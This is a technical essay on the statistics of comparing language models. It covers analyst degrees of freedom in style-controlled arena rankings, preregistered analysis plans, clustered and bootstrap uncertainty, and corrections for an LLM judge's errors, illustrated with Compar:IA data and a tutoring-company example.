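Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how an honest analyst who runs only one analysis can still get an unreliable result. Suppose an evaluator notices that model A's answers are full of emoji and adds an emoji count to the regression, but would have added a table count instead if model B's answers had been full of tables. Either choice is sensible, but the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were really tied) is correct only if the evaluator would have fitted the same regression whatever the answers looked like. Since the evaluator would have fitted a different one, the real chance of a false finding can be higher than the reported one.

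This differs from "fishing", in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the best. Gelman and Loken regret that the word became popular, because researchers who know they didn't fish tend to conclude that they have no problem.

Stating the hypothesis in advance is not enough either, because one hypothesis can fit many results. In their invented example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on mathematics problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. A difference only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would a difference only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. "Model A is better" is at least as flexible, since a lead on all prompts, a lead on hard prompts or a lead after style control would each support it.

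One of their real cases is a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. The effect was not significant among American subjects when the researchers used the questionnaire from their Danish sample. It became significant after they removed two questions that seemed unreliable in the United States. Removing the questions may have been right, but the researchers decided to do so after seeing the data.

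### Forty-eight defensible rankings

A style-controlled ranking offers plenty of such decisions. Evaluators have already used every option in this table.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of length difference | Tanh of the standardized difference (AlpacaEval); difference divided by the sum (Arena); standardized raw difference (Compar:IA) |
| Features | Length; length and markdown; length, markdown, emoji and tone; length, markdown and loading time |
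| Ties | Count as half a win; drop |
| Regularization | None; a penalty on large length coefficients |

The options combine into 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses, before anyone has decided which votes to exclude.

Suppose two models are truly tied and an evaluator tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a false finding is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

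With 48 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91%. But analyses of the same votes are far from independent, because a lucky run of votes for A raises A's score in nearly all of them. If all the analyses always agreed, the chance would stay at 5%. If the test statistics for every pair of analyses had a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 13% for ten analyses and 19% for 48. The correlation removes most of the increase, but 19% is still almost four times the nominal 5% rate.

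These calculations account only for chance. Gelman and Loken point out that multiple comparisons matter less when real differences are large and samples are big. Arenas have big samples, but the differences between leading models are small. A big sample also doesn't help when two analyses disagree systematically. In the earlier example where two models never wrote equally long answers, the win rate ranged from 52.6% to 58.5% depending on how the analyst measured length. More verdicts would make each figure more precise but wouldn't remove the differences between them. An evaluator who chooses among these figures after seeing the results can therefore influence the ranking, no matter how much data there is.

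### How often trialists depart from their plans

The FDA says trial sponsors should specify the detailed procedure for covariate adjustment "before any unblinding of comparative data", meaning before anyone can compare outcomes between the treatment groups. FDA reviewers give most weight to that prespecified primary analysis, not to later analyses that use other models or covariates.

Trialists often fail to fix their analysis in advance. Saquib, Saquib and Ioannidis (2013), in *Practices and impact of primary outcome adjustment in randomized controlled trials*, examined 199 trials from leading medical journals. They could compare the published adjustment with an earlier plan for 60 of these trials, and the two differed in 28, usually because the publication included an analysis that wasn't in the plan. Public registries were little help in detecting these discrepancies, because only 9 of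 162 registry entries included any information about adjustment.

The choice sometimes affected the conclusion. Forty comparisons had both an adjusted and an unadjusted result, and in seven of them only one of the two was statistically significant. In six of those seven, the trialists emphasized the result that was more favorable to the experimental treatment. But seven is a small number, and trials that departed from their plans were not more likely to report a significant effect (15 of 28, compared with 20 of 32 that followed their plans). The study is better evidence that trialists can influence a result this way than that they routinely do.

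It also reports that trialists adjusted for baseline variables in 60% of trials where they had found a significant imbalance at baseline, compared with 38% of the others. Many of them apparently decided whether to adjust by looking at the data, which is a clear case of forking paths.

A vague plan leaves the analyst almost as much freedom as no plan. Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, compared 89 trials with their earliest available plans. They found at least one unexplained discrepancy in 54 trials (61%) and a discrepancy involving covariates in 23. Sixteen of those 23 had switched between adjusted and unadjusted analyses or changed the list of covariates. In the other seven, the plan did not mention covariates, lacked detail or let the analyst choose later. A plan to adjust for "important baseline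 covariates" falls into this last group unless it specifies how to identify them.

More detailed planning seems to reduce unexplained discrepancies. They occurred in 48% of trials with a separate statistical analysis plan and 74% of trials without one, though more careful trialists may be more likely to write such a plan. In the studies that *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* reviews, the share of trials whose analysis methods differed between documents ranges from 3 of 42 to 7 of 8.

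Evaluators can hide the models' identities from the analyst as well as fix the analysis plan early. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) specified all analyses in advance, replaced the models' names with random labels and let only an independent statistician see the data. Random labels alone may not hide the identity of a model with a distinctive style, so whoever prepares the data should also withhold each model's average length and formatting from the analyst until the plan is final.

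### The French arena

The Compar:IA data show how much these choices matter when there are many votes. The French culture ministry and the government's digital directorate run the Compar:IA site. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French-language votes from its July 2026 release, leaving out ties, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

The analysts had to make several decisions before fitting any model. In 11.2% of the conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so counting all the text would have included words the user had not seen when voting. They rebuilt each answer as it stood at the time of the vote and removed any hidden reasoning the site had stored with it. Another team could easily have overlooked either point and obtained different lengths for the same answers.

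Their main analysis measures five kinds of formatting. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise with a one-standard-deviation lead in each.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Every estimate shrinks in the second column because the features tend to appear together. When a feature is fitted alone, its estimate also includes some of the effects of the others.

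A larger model adds length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. In this model, the figure for bold text falls to +11.0%, and the figure for lists is +1.7% and no longer significant. The model uses only 127,092 votes because some answers lacked one of the added measurements. On those same votes, a model with only the formatting features gives +20.4% for bold text, so the fall to +11.0% comes from the added features, not the lost votes.

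Collecting the estimates for bold text from across the study gives a sense of the range.

| Analysis | Bold text |
|---|---|
| Joint model without terms for which model answered | +29.1% |
| Bold text alone | +27.0% |
| Formatting features, with extreme values capped | +22.3% |
| Formatting features, votes with every measurement | +20.4% |
| Formatting features, randomly paired models only | +20.2% |
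| Formatting features, all votes | +19.0% |
| Joint model, randomly paired models only | +12.4% |
| Joint model | +11.0% |

The first row is hard to defend because it mixes the appeal of bold text with the strength of the models that use it. The others are all reasonable answers to some question, and they range from 11% to 27%. Even capping the most extreme 1% of values at each end, which few readers would notice in a methods section, changes the figure by about three points. Capping also changes the size of a standard deviation, so the figures with and without it are not in quite the same units.

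The associations also vary with conversation length and task. In the joint model, the figure for bold text is +15.8% when the user voted after one message and +3.1% after a longer conversation. Users decide whether to continue, so this doesn't show that talking longer makes people ignore bold text. Code blocks seem irrelevant on average, but they are associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. The researchers sorted requests into tasks using simple keyword rules that nobody has validated, so the code-block figures are exploratory.

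Adjustment changes the ranking substantially. Adjusting for formatting moves Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The joint model moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, with GPT-5.3 rising 43 places and the open model gpt-oss-120b falling 48. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings still correlate at 0.93, so a high correlation across a whole leaderboard is little evidence that any one model's position is stable.

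The versions' predictive accuracies are too close to determine which one to publish. The regression predicts 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting features, 63.7% with length added and 64.2% with everything included. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared each ranking with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The figures below are rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
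|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowers all seven correlations, while full adjustment lowers six and raises one, but the 95% interval for every change includes zero. The seven results are not independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows. Adjusting for formatting slightly raises agreement with Arena's preference rankings in all four comparisons, but these increases are not statistically significant either.

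These results don't show that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to measured capability, or that it does harm. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics, science or programming, and a ranking of everyday answers could improve without agreeing better with FrontierMath. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that style control moves furthest on the live site.

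Evaluators can also choose whichever benchmark supports the ranking they prefer. Someone who preferred the fully adjusted ranking could cite Aider Polyglot, someone who preferred the formatting adjustment could cite Arena, and someone who preferred the raw ranking could cite the other benchmarks. An evaluator who plans to validate an adjustment against a benchmark should name the benchmark beforehand.

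### Choosing the ranking that looks right

Compar:IA applies its own style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on the live leaderboard and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The controlled ranking looks much more believable to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be among the best models. Zilinskas and colleagues call this face validity and distinguish it from independent validation, because the expectation comes from earlier beliefs and other tests. Some results still looked odd with the control on, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, stayed in 4th place while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

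Prior beliefs can help evaluators spot a flawed method. If GPT-5.3 does well on other good tests, a method that ranks it 47th deserves suspicion. But if evaluators choose a method because its result matches their beliefs, that result can't also support those beliefs. Suppose an evaluator tries specifications until GPT-5.3 comes first. The published table will then put GPT-5.3 first whether or not it is the best model, so readers learn only what the evaluator already thought of it.

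Choosing a coefficient because it makes the rankings look right causes the most trouble for less familiar models. An evaluator has firm expectations about perhaps ten famous models and none about the other hundred, so the coefficient is chosen to make the famous models' positions look right, and the other models' positions then depend on it too.

An implausible ranking is still a good reason to look for mistakes. The evaluator might find a reversed sign, or hidden reasoning counted as part of the answer. Those are errors whichever model benefits, so correcting them is safe. The evaluator can test a correction by asking whether they would still make it if it moved the ranking in the direction they didn't want.

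### Updating the features or freezing them

Arena's adjustment has changed several times since LMSYS introduced it in August 2024 with four features (length and three kinds of markdown). In April 2025, LMArena proposed adding the number of emoji and the tone of each answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but in the regression the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. This suggests that most of the advantage came from other differences between the answers or the models.

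With the new features, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena had recently been criticized for the high rank of that version of Maverick, which people noticed for its cheerful, emoji-filled answers. The new features were a reasonable response, but they are also an example of a forking path, since a controversy over a model with a different habit would probably have led to different features.

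Adjusting for tone is risky because tone depends partly on content. LMArena illustrates a "very negative" tone with a blunt reply to the question of when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply is correct that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. LMArena acknowledges that tone may be correlated with quality in ways its regression doesn't capture.

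LMArena said it would soon extend sentiment control to every category. Arena's public changelog, which began in July 2025, has no entry about sentiment or emoji, so it doesn't show whether controls for them were ever added to the default ranking. It does show that Arena changed its vote weighting in July 2025 to offset some models appearing more often than others, dropped style control from the search leaderboard that August, and added the terms for position and shared organization in May 2026.

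The way prompts are classified can also change a leaderboard. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a sharp drop in the share of prompts labelled as instruction following in April 2025. Most of the drop came from switching the labelling model from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek V3. Anyone who stratified by those labels would have seen the mix of prompts shift even though users had hardly changed what they asked.

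There are strong reasons to update the list of features an adjustment covers. If the list never changes, developers can learn which habits the adjustment corrects for and which still raise their scores, so they may replace bold text with emoji. Evaluators also learn more about the effects of style. After Arena found that style worked differently in search, it would have been unreasonable to keep the old rule there just because it came first.

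The argument for freezing the method is that every update is a chance to steer the results, and that readers can't tell whether a model rose because it improved or because the method changed. In September 2026 Arena redefined the "steerability" score on its leaderboard for AI agents. The old score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. That is a real flaw, and the new definition is better. But in explaining the change, Arena also mentioned that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score missed this advantage. When a score is changed partly because certain models ranked too low, outsiders have some reason to wonder whether an equally serious flaw that favored those models would have received the same attention.

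Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the ranking code is open source and that Arena releases part of its data. Outsiders can therefore audit a change, which is a considerable safeguard. But they can't tell from a log entry published when a change takes effect which alternatives the staff tried first.

A better compromise is to publish dated versions of the adjustment method. An arena could keep its features fixed for six months and announce the next version before collecting the votes it will apply to. During the changeover it could publish both rankings, so readers can see how much of each model's change in rank comes from the method. It would still correct obvious errors immediately. Developers could exploit the fixed features for up to six months, but this is tolerable because retraining a model takes time.

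### A plan written in advance

Suppose a tutoring company is using a language model as the judge to decide whether to replace model B with model A. The company could write down the following before running the judge on either model's answers.

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The share of students' questions on which the judge would prefer A's answer if it credited content but not length itself |
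| Prompts | 1,000 questions drawn at random from last term's traffic |
| Judge | One dated version of one model, with its exact instructions and settings; it sees each pair in both orders |
| Features | Length only; software removes headings, bold text and bullets from both answers |
| Transform | Difference in word count divided by the sum, without capping |
| Ties | Half a win each, including pairs where the two orders give different winners |
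| Exclusions | Only questions where a server fails twice; refusals stay in |
| Primary analysis | Logistic regression of the verdict on the length difference, with no penalty; subtract the length bias measured in an earlier paired experiment and average the predicted probabilities |
| Decision rule | Switch to A only if the whole 95% interval lies above 50% |
| Sensitivity analyses | Raw win rate; full length control; the two other length transforms; ties dropped; a second named judge |
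| Changes | A dated log with reasons; the original analysis appears in the report as well |

The primary analysis targets the warranted preference. Among the sensitivity analyses, the raw win rate estimates the overall preference, and full length control is meant to estimate the equal-length preference. Because these are different quantities, disagreement with the primary result isn't by itself a sign of error.

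The plan needs to name the exact version of the judge because a different one can give a different answer, as the title of the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) says. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. Nine language models scored British jobs on the same index of exposure to AI. Their rankings of the jobs agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the rater.

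The rules for excluding answers should be set in advance as carefully as the regression. If the company could discard "unusable" answers after seeing the verdicts, it could remove A's worst failures without changing the regression. Keeping refusals in the data prevents a model from scoring higher by refusing questions it would have lost.

A plan can include decisions that depend on the data, as long as it states the exact rule. For example, the company could commit to reporting only the raw win rate if fewer than 50 pairs of answers are within 10% of each other in length. A vague rule such as "adjust if the lengths look too different" would leave the decision to someone who already knows the result. With an exact rule, the company can also simulate the whole procedure beforehand on invented verdicts from tied models and check how often it gives a false finding.

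Fixing the analysis in advance doesn't require a large organization. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports a study whose judging cost about $95. Before judging began, the researchers registered four comparisons, a correction for testing all four, and their treatment of ties. They added a dated addendum four days later and kept a log of deviations from the plan.

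Analysts who prespecify their analysis can still explore the data afterwards. Gelman and Loken think it is completely reasonable for scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of what they find. If the company discovers that A does much better on chemistry, it should say so, label the finding as exploratory and test it on new questions before relying on it.

### Showing every specification

Arenas can't write an analysis plan for votes they have already analysed, and even a good plan contains choices that another evaluator would have made differently. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers three alternatives to preregistration: a stricter significance threshold, sensitivity analyses, and abandoning this style of hypothesis testing. For 48 analyses, the simplest stricter threshold divides 5% by 48, so a gap would have to be about 3.3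 standard errors, instead of 2, to count as significant. This threshold is too strict for analyses that mostly agree, and it doesn't address systematic disagreements between them.

A specification curve shows those disagreements. The evaluator runs every defensible analysis and plots the results from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks which options each analysis used. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), each point is the ratio of a new estimate to the published one, and the grid covers the three choices that most often invalidated the published result. Curves can become too long to read easily, so *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which reports 960 combinations of decisions for one study, splits them by algorithm and statistical test.

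Suppose 32 of the 48 style-controlled analyses put A ahead of B and 16 put it behind, and the grid shows that those 16 are exactly the ones using the tanh transform. Then the winner depends on the assumed shape of the length effect, and not on the features, the tie rule or the penalty. The evaluator would next check how many pairs of answers have similar lengths, since the shape matters most when few pairs do.

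The two-thirds of analyses that favor A do not imply a two-thirds chance that A is better, because the proportion depends on how many options the evaluator happened to list. Adding one more variant of tanh that also favored B would put B ahead in half of the analyses. For the same reason, there is no particular reason to treat the median of a curve as the right answer. Analyses with different estimands should go on separate curves, because a raw win rate and a length-controlled one can differ when both are correct. A curve also needs a fixed list of options, or the evaluator can quietly leave out the inconvenient ones.

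Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw ranking beside just a few prespecified adjusted rankings. For most readers, this is probably more useful than a graph with 48 points. The full curve suits a technical appendix, where other evaluators can see which analysis choices matter.

### Choosing on one set of votes and reporting on another

When evaluators don't know enough to fix the features in advance, they can choose them using part of the data and report results on the rest. This resembles the FDA's advice to select covariates from earlier studies. With 500 prompts, an evaluator might use 150 to compare specifications, record the chosen one, and then calculate the win rate on the other 350. The standard error for a win rate near 50% rises modestly, from 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

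The split should keep all verdicts on the same prompt together, because otherwise the same lucky answer can influence both halves. In an arena, it should ideally keep each user's votes together too. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers, so splitting by date is the nearest substitute. Agreement with trusted labels is a good criterion for choosing the analysis, and the best votes to label are those on which the rankings disagree. The raw and formatting-adjusted rankings predict different winners in only 7,273 of the Compar:IA votes, or 5.3%.

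Held-out data protect against a specification that favors one model by luck, but not against one that favors it systematically. If the tanh transform favors B on the first 150 prompts because of its shape, it will also favor B on the other 350. An evaluator who chose the transform for that reason will see the result replicate and may take this as confirmation. One way to avoid this is to choose the specification using models that are no longer being compared, such as those the arena has retired, so that nobody involved has a stake in which of them wins.

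Developers can also exploit luck. If a company privately tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with a standard error of 5 rating points, the highest-scoring one will be rated about 8 points too high on average. This is a large advantage when 21.6 points separate first place from tenth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a provider's top score on Chatbot Arena appeared to rise with the number of models it had released there, though this may be because stronger companies release more models.

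Arena lets developers test several variants before release. It marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. These votes are held-out data, because the developer hadn't seen them when it picked the variant. They completely remove the advantage of choosing among variants only if the final score leaves out the earlier votes. If Arena combines the earlier and fresh votes, and half of the total come from before the release, about 4 of the 8 points of advantage remain.

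## Estimating uncertainty and reporting the result

Suppose the tutoring company has carried out the plan it wrote in advance. The judge compared models A and B on 1,000 questions in both orders, giving 2,000 verdicts. A won in both orders on 500 questions, B won in both on 340, and the two verdicts disagreed on 160. Counting each disagreement as half a win, A's raw win rate is (500 + 80) / 1,000 = 58.0%. Before publishing an adjusted figure, the company needs to know how much chance and the judge's mistakes could each have changed it.

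### Counting prompts, not verdicts

The judge sees the same two answers in both orders, and its second verdict mostly repeats its first, so the 2,000 verdicts are not independent. Giving each question one score (1, ½ or 0) and using the spread of the 1,000 scores gives a standard error of 1.43 points. Treating the verdicts as independent would give √(0.58 × 0.42 / 2,000) = 1.10 points. Repeating every comparison five times would reduce that second figure to 0.49 points, although the company would have learned almost nothing more about how A does on other questions.

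Statisticians call groups of related observations clusters. If each cluster has m verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of r, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times what the simple formula gives. Here m is 2 and r is 0.67, so the factor is 1.67. Miller gives a version for clusters of any size, which adds up the products of deviations within each cluster:

SE² = SE²(simple) + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over all i ≠ j in the same cluster

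The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the increase was only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

In an arena, the cluster should be the voter, because someone who prefers long answers brings that preference to every vote. With 10,000 votes and a correlation r of 0.1 between votes by the same person, the standard error is 18% larger than if the votes were independent when 2,000 people cast five votes each, and 4.6 times as large when 50 people cast 200 each.

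### Refitting the adjustment in every resample

For an adjusted win rate, the easiest way to get an interval is usually the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question brings along both answers, both orders, all reruns and any human label.
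2. Repeat the whole adjustment on this sample, including any standardizing of lengths.
3. Record the adjusted win rate.
4. Do this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

An arena would resample voters instead, keeping all of each voter's votes together. *JudgeSense* (2026) resamples items for the same reason, and its software requires the analyst to name the clustering unit so that they can't omit it by accident. If two models face a common opponent, the analyst should use each resample for both models to preserve the pairing of their scores.

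Skipping step 2 and reusing the original coefficients treats estimates as if they were known. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured the effect of this for a method that fits a curve to a few trusted labels and uses it to correct a judge's scores. When they treated the curve as known, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Adding an estimate of the curve's error, from refits that each left out part of the labels, raised this to 70% to 89%. Refitting the curve in every bootstrap sample and correcting for its bias raised it to 93% to 99%.

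Several methods hold a first stage fixed in this way. AlpacaEval fixes its estimate of each instruction's difficulty, which probably matters little because each estimate draws on verdicts on more than a hundred models. Ruan and colleagues fix their estimates of annotators' reliability, which is riskier if experts have checked only a few of an annotator's labels. The tutoring company subtracts a length bias that it measured in a separate experiment, so its bootstrap should resample that experiment too.

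### Reruns, new answers and new judges

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers, even when its instructions stay the same and its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same answers. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

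For Gemini, these changes mostly cancelled out, and none of the ten models tested switched between winning and losing against the baseline. But Ayyagari couldn't separate the models in four to six of the nine neighboring pairs on Gemini's leaderboards, mainly because there were too few prompts. Adding prompts would therefore help more than rerunning the judge.

The models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. An evaluator can generate several answers per prompt and average the results, keeping all the answers to a prompt in one cluster. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

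Changing the judge can have a larger effect than any of this. On Arena-Hard, Gemini put 18% to 29% of model pairs in the opposite order from each of the two Claude Sonnet judges, and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on about 5 of the 45 pairs. A length cap had cut off some answers, which may have affected these figures. Still, an interval based on one judge leaves out disagreement between judges.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

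The intervals so far describe how precisely the company has measured one judge's preferences. To estimate what teachers would prefer, it also has to account for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests.

People first give their own verdicts on a calibration sample that the judge has also seen. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is how often it chooses A when people choose A. Its specificity, q₀, is how often it chooses B when people choose B. If people prefer A at a rate θ, the judge chooses A at the rate

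p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For an observed win rate of 60%, a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.85, this is 0.40 / 0.65 = 61.5%. The change is small because this judge's two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is about 57%. The net error grows as the true rate moves away from that point. The judge's win rate for A would be 46% if people preferred A 40% of the time, and 72% if they preferred it 80% of the time.

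The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. With 1,000 judged pairs and a calibration sample of 200, in half of which people chose A, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' formula runs from 52.4% to 71.5%. The raw interval is 57.0% to 63.0%. Judging an unlimited number of further pairs would narrow the corrected margin only from 9.6 points to 8.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates.

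The human labels may be more useful on their own. Two hundred human verdicts on randomly chosen pairs would give a margin of error of 6.7 points. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can do better than using the same labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

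They also tested the correction itself on Arena votes for six older models. They ran the test over 100 random splits, using 10% of the votes for calibration and the rest for testing. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order.

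| Judge | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already nearly right, so calibrating on a small sample added more error through noise than it removed by correcting bias. The test against trusted anchors described earlier could detect such cases.

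### When the judge's errors depend on length

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration sample and in the new comparison. A judge that favors long answers can break this assumption, for example if the company takes its error rates from an older sample in which A's answer was longer half the time, and that share is different in the new comparison.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge's choice of A if people are evenly split |
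|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer longer | 0.95 | 0.70 | 62.5% |
| A's answer shorter | 0.75 | 0.90 | 42.5% |
| Whole sample | 0.85 | 0.80 | 52.5% |

In the new comparison, A's answer is longer on seven questions out of eight, and people have no preference between the models, so the true figure is 50%. The judge chooses A 7/8 × 62.5% + 1/8 × 42.5% = 60% of the time. Because the correction uses one pair of error rates, it again gives 61.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

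Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group, and combining the results. In this example, both groups come out at exactly 50%. However, each group needs its own labels. A difference in accuracy between the groups does not by itself show a length bias. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge was right 63.7% of the time on short answers and 72.8% on long ones, yet length did not systematically bias its errors.

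A simpler remedy is to draw the calibration pairs at random from the comparison. Seven-eighths of them would then have a longer answer from A, and a single pair of error rates would give 50% even if the company had not considered length. The company could also use this sample for prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labeled pairs to the judge's overall win rate. Here that gives 60 − 10 = 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out when methods of this kind are more precise than a correction based on error rates.

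Borrowed error rates are especially risky when an evaluator scores two models separately and subtracts the scores. Fiedler (2026) studied this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. The correction divides by J, which is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using the same pair of error rates for both models led to a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

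Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the gap between the two values, but notes that a small gap doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. In the example above, J is 0.65 whether A's answer is longer or shorter, and the shared correction still fails.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan use length as an input to the calibration. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more trusted source, which they call the oracle, scores a small share of them. A regression, f, then predicts the oracle's score from the cheap score and the answer's length. The estimate for each system is

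average of f over all answers + average of (oracle score − f) over the labeled answers

The second term uses predictions from fits that left out the prompt in question, so that no label helps to predict itself.

Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this calibration uses length only to predict the oracle's label, so a long answer keeps any credit the oracle would give it. Before applying the calibration to a new system, the evaluator collects perhaps 50 to 200 oracle labels for that system and tests whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates or withholds the score.

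The main test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5, at 16 times the price, as the oracle. Four of the five systems were ordinary Llama set-ups, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The cheap judge's raw scores ordered 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly. Calibration raised this to 91.8%, and adding length to the calibration raised it to 94.4%. The 95% intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value. With about 5,000 prompts and oracle labels on 5% of them, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth the cost of using the oracle throughout. The unhelpful system failed the test for reusing the calibration, which overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

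These results support calibration more strongly than they support adding length. Adding length improved the ordering but slightly increased the typical error of the scores, from 0.022 to 0.026. The oracle was also a language model, GPT-5, and if it favors long answers, the method will reproduce that bias.

In a separate test on 9,999 pairs with human preferences, the calibrated estimate was typically off by 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the correction by Lee and colleagues. This is partly because the calibration uses the judge's graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. But when A won 30% or 70% of the calibration pairs instead of about 50%, the calibrated estimate was off by 14 points, while the correction based on error rates stayed accurate. Drawing the labeled pairs at random from the comparison itself avoids this problem too.

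### A complete report

Before judging began, the tutoring company added a step to its plan in which teachers would compare the two answers to 200 randomly chosen questions, judging content and ignoring length. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 58.0% (55.2 to 60.8) |
| **Main result: judge's length bias removed** | **56.2% (53.1 to 59.4)** |
| Full length control | 54.8% (51.5 to 58.1) |
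| Length coefficient in the regression | 0.90 (0.44 to 1.36) |
| Judge's length bias in the paired experiment | 0.50 (0.11 to 0.89) |
| Relative length difference (positive if A's answer is longer) | Mean 0.15; middle half of questions from −0.02 to 0.32 |
| Questions on which A's answer was longer | 726 of 1,000 |
| Pairs within 10% of each other in length | 133, of which A won 56% |
| Raw win rate in five reruns | 57.6% to 58.4% |
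| Teachers' preference for A | 55.0% (48.1 to 61.9) |
| Agreement with teachers where both orders gave the same winner | 138 of 170 |
| Win rate corrected to teachers' verdicts | 55.5% (49.2 to 61.8) |

The company also repeated the main analysis with one change at a time. It measured the length bias again for each of the other judges.

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Tanh of the standardized length difference | 55.9% (52.6 to 59.2) |
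| Plain difference in words | 56.4% (53.2 to 59.6) |
| Ties dropped | 57.7% (54.1 to 61.3) |
| A second judge | 54.4% (51.2 to 57.6) |
| A newer version of the first judge | 55.7% (52.5 to 58.9) |

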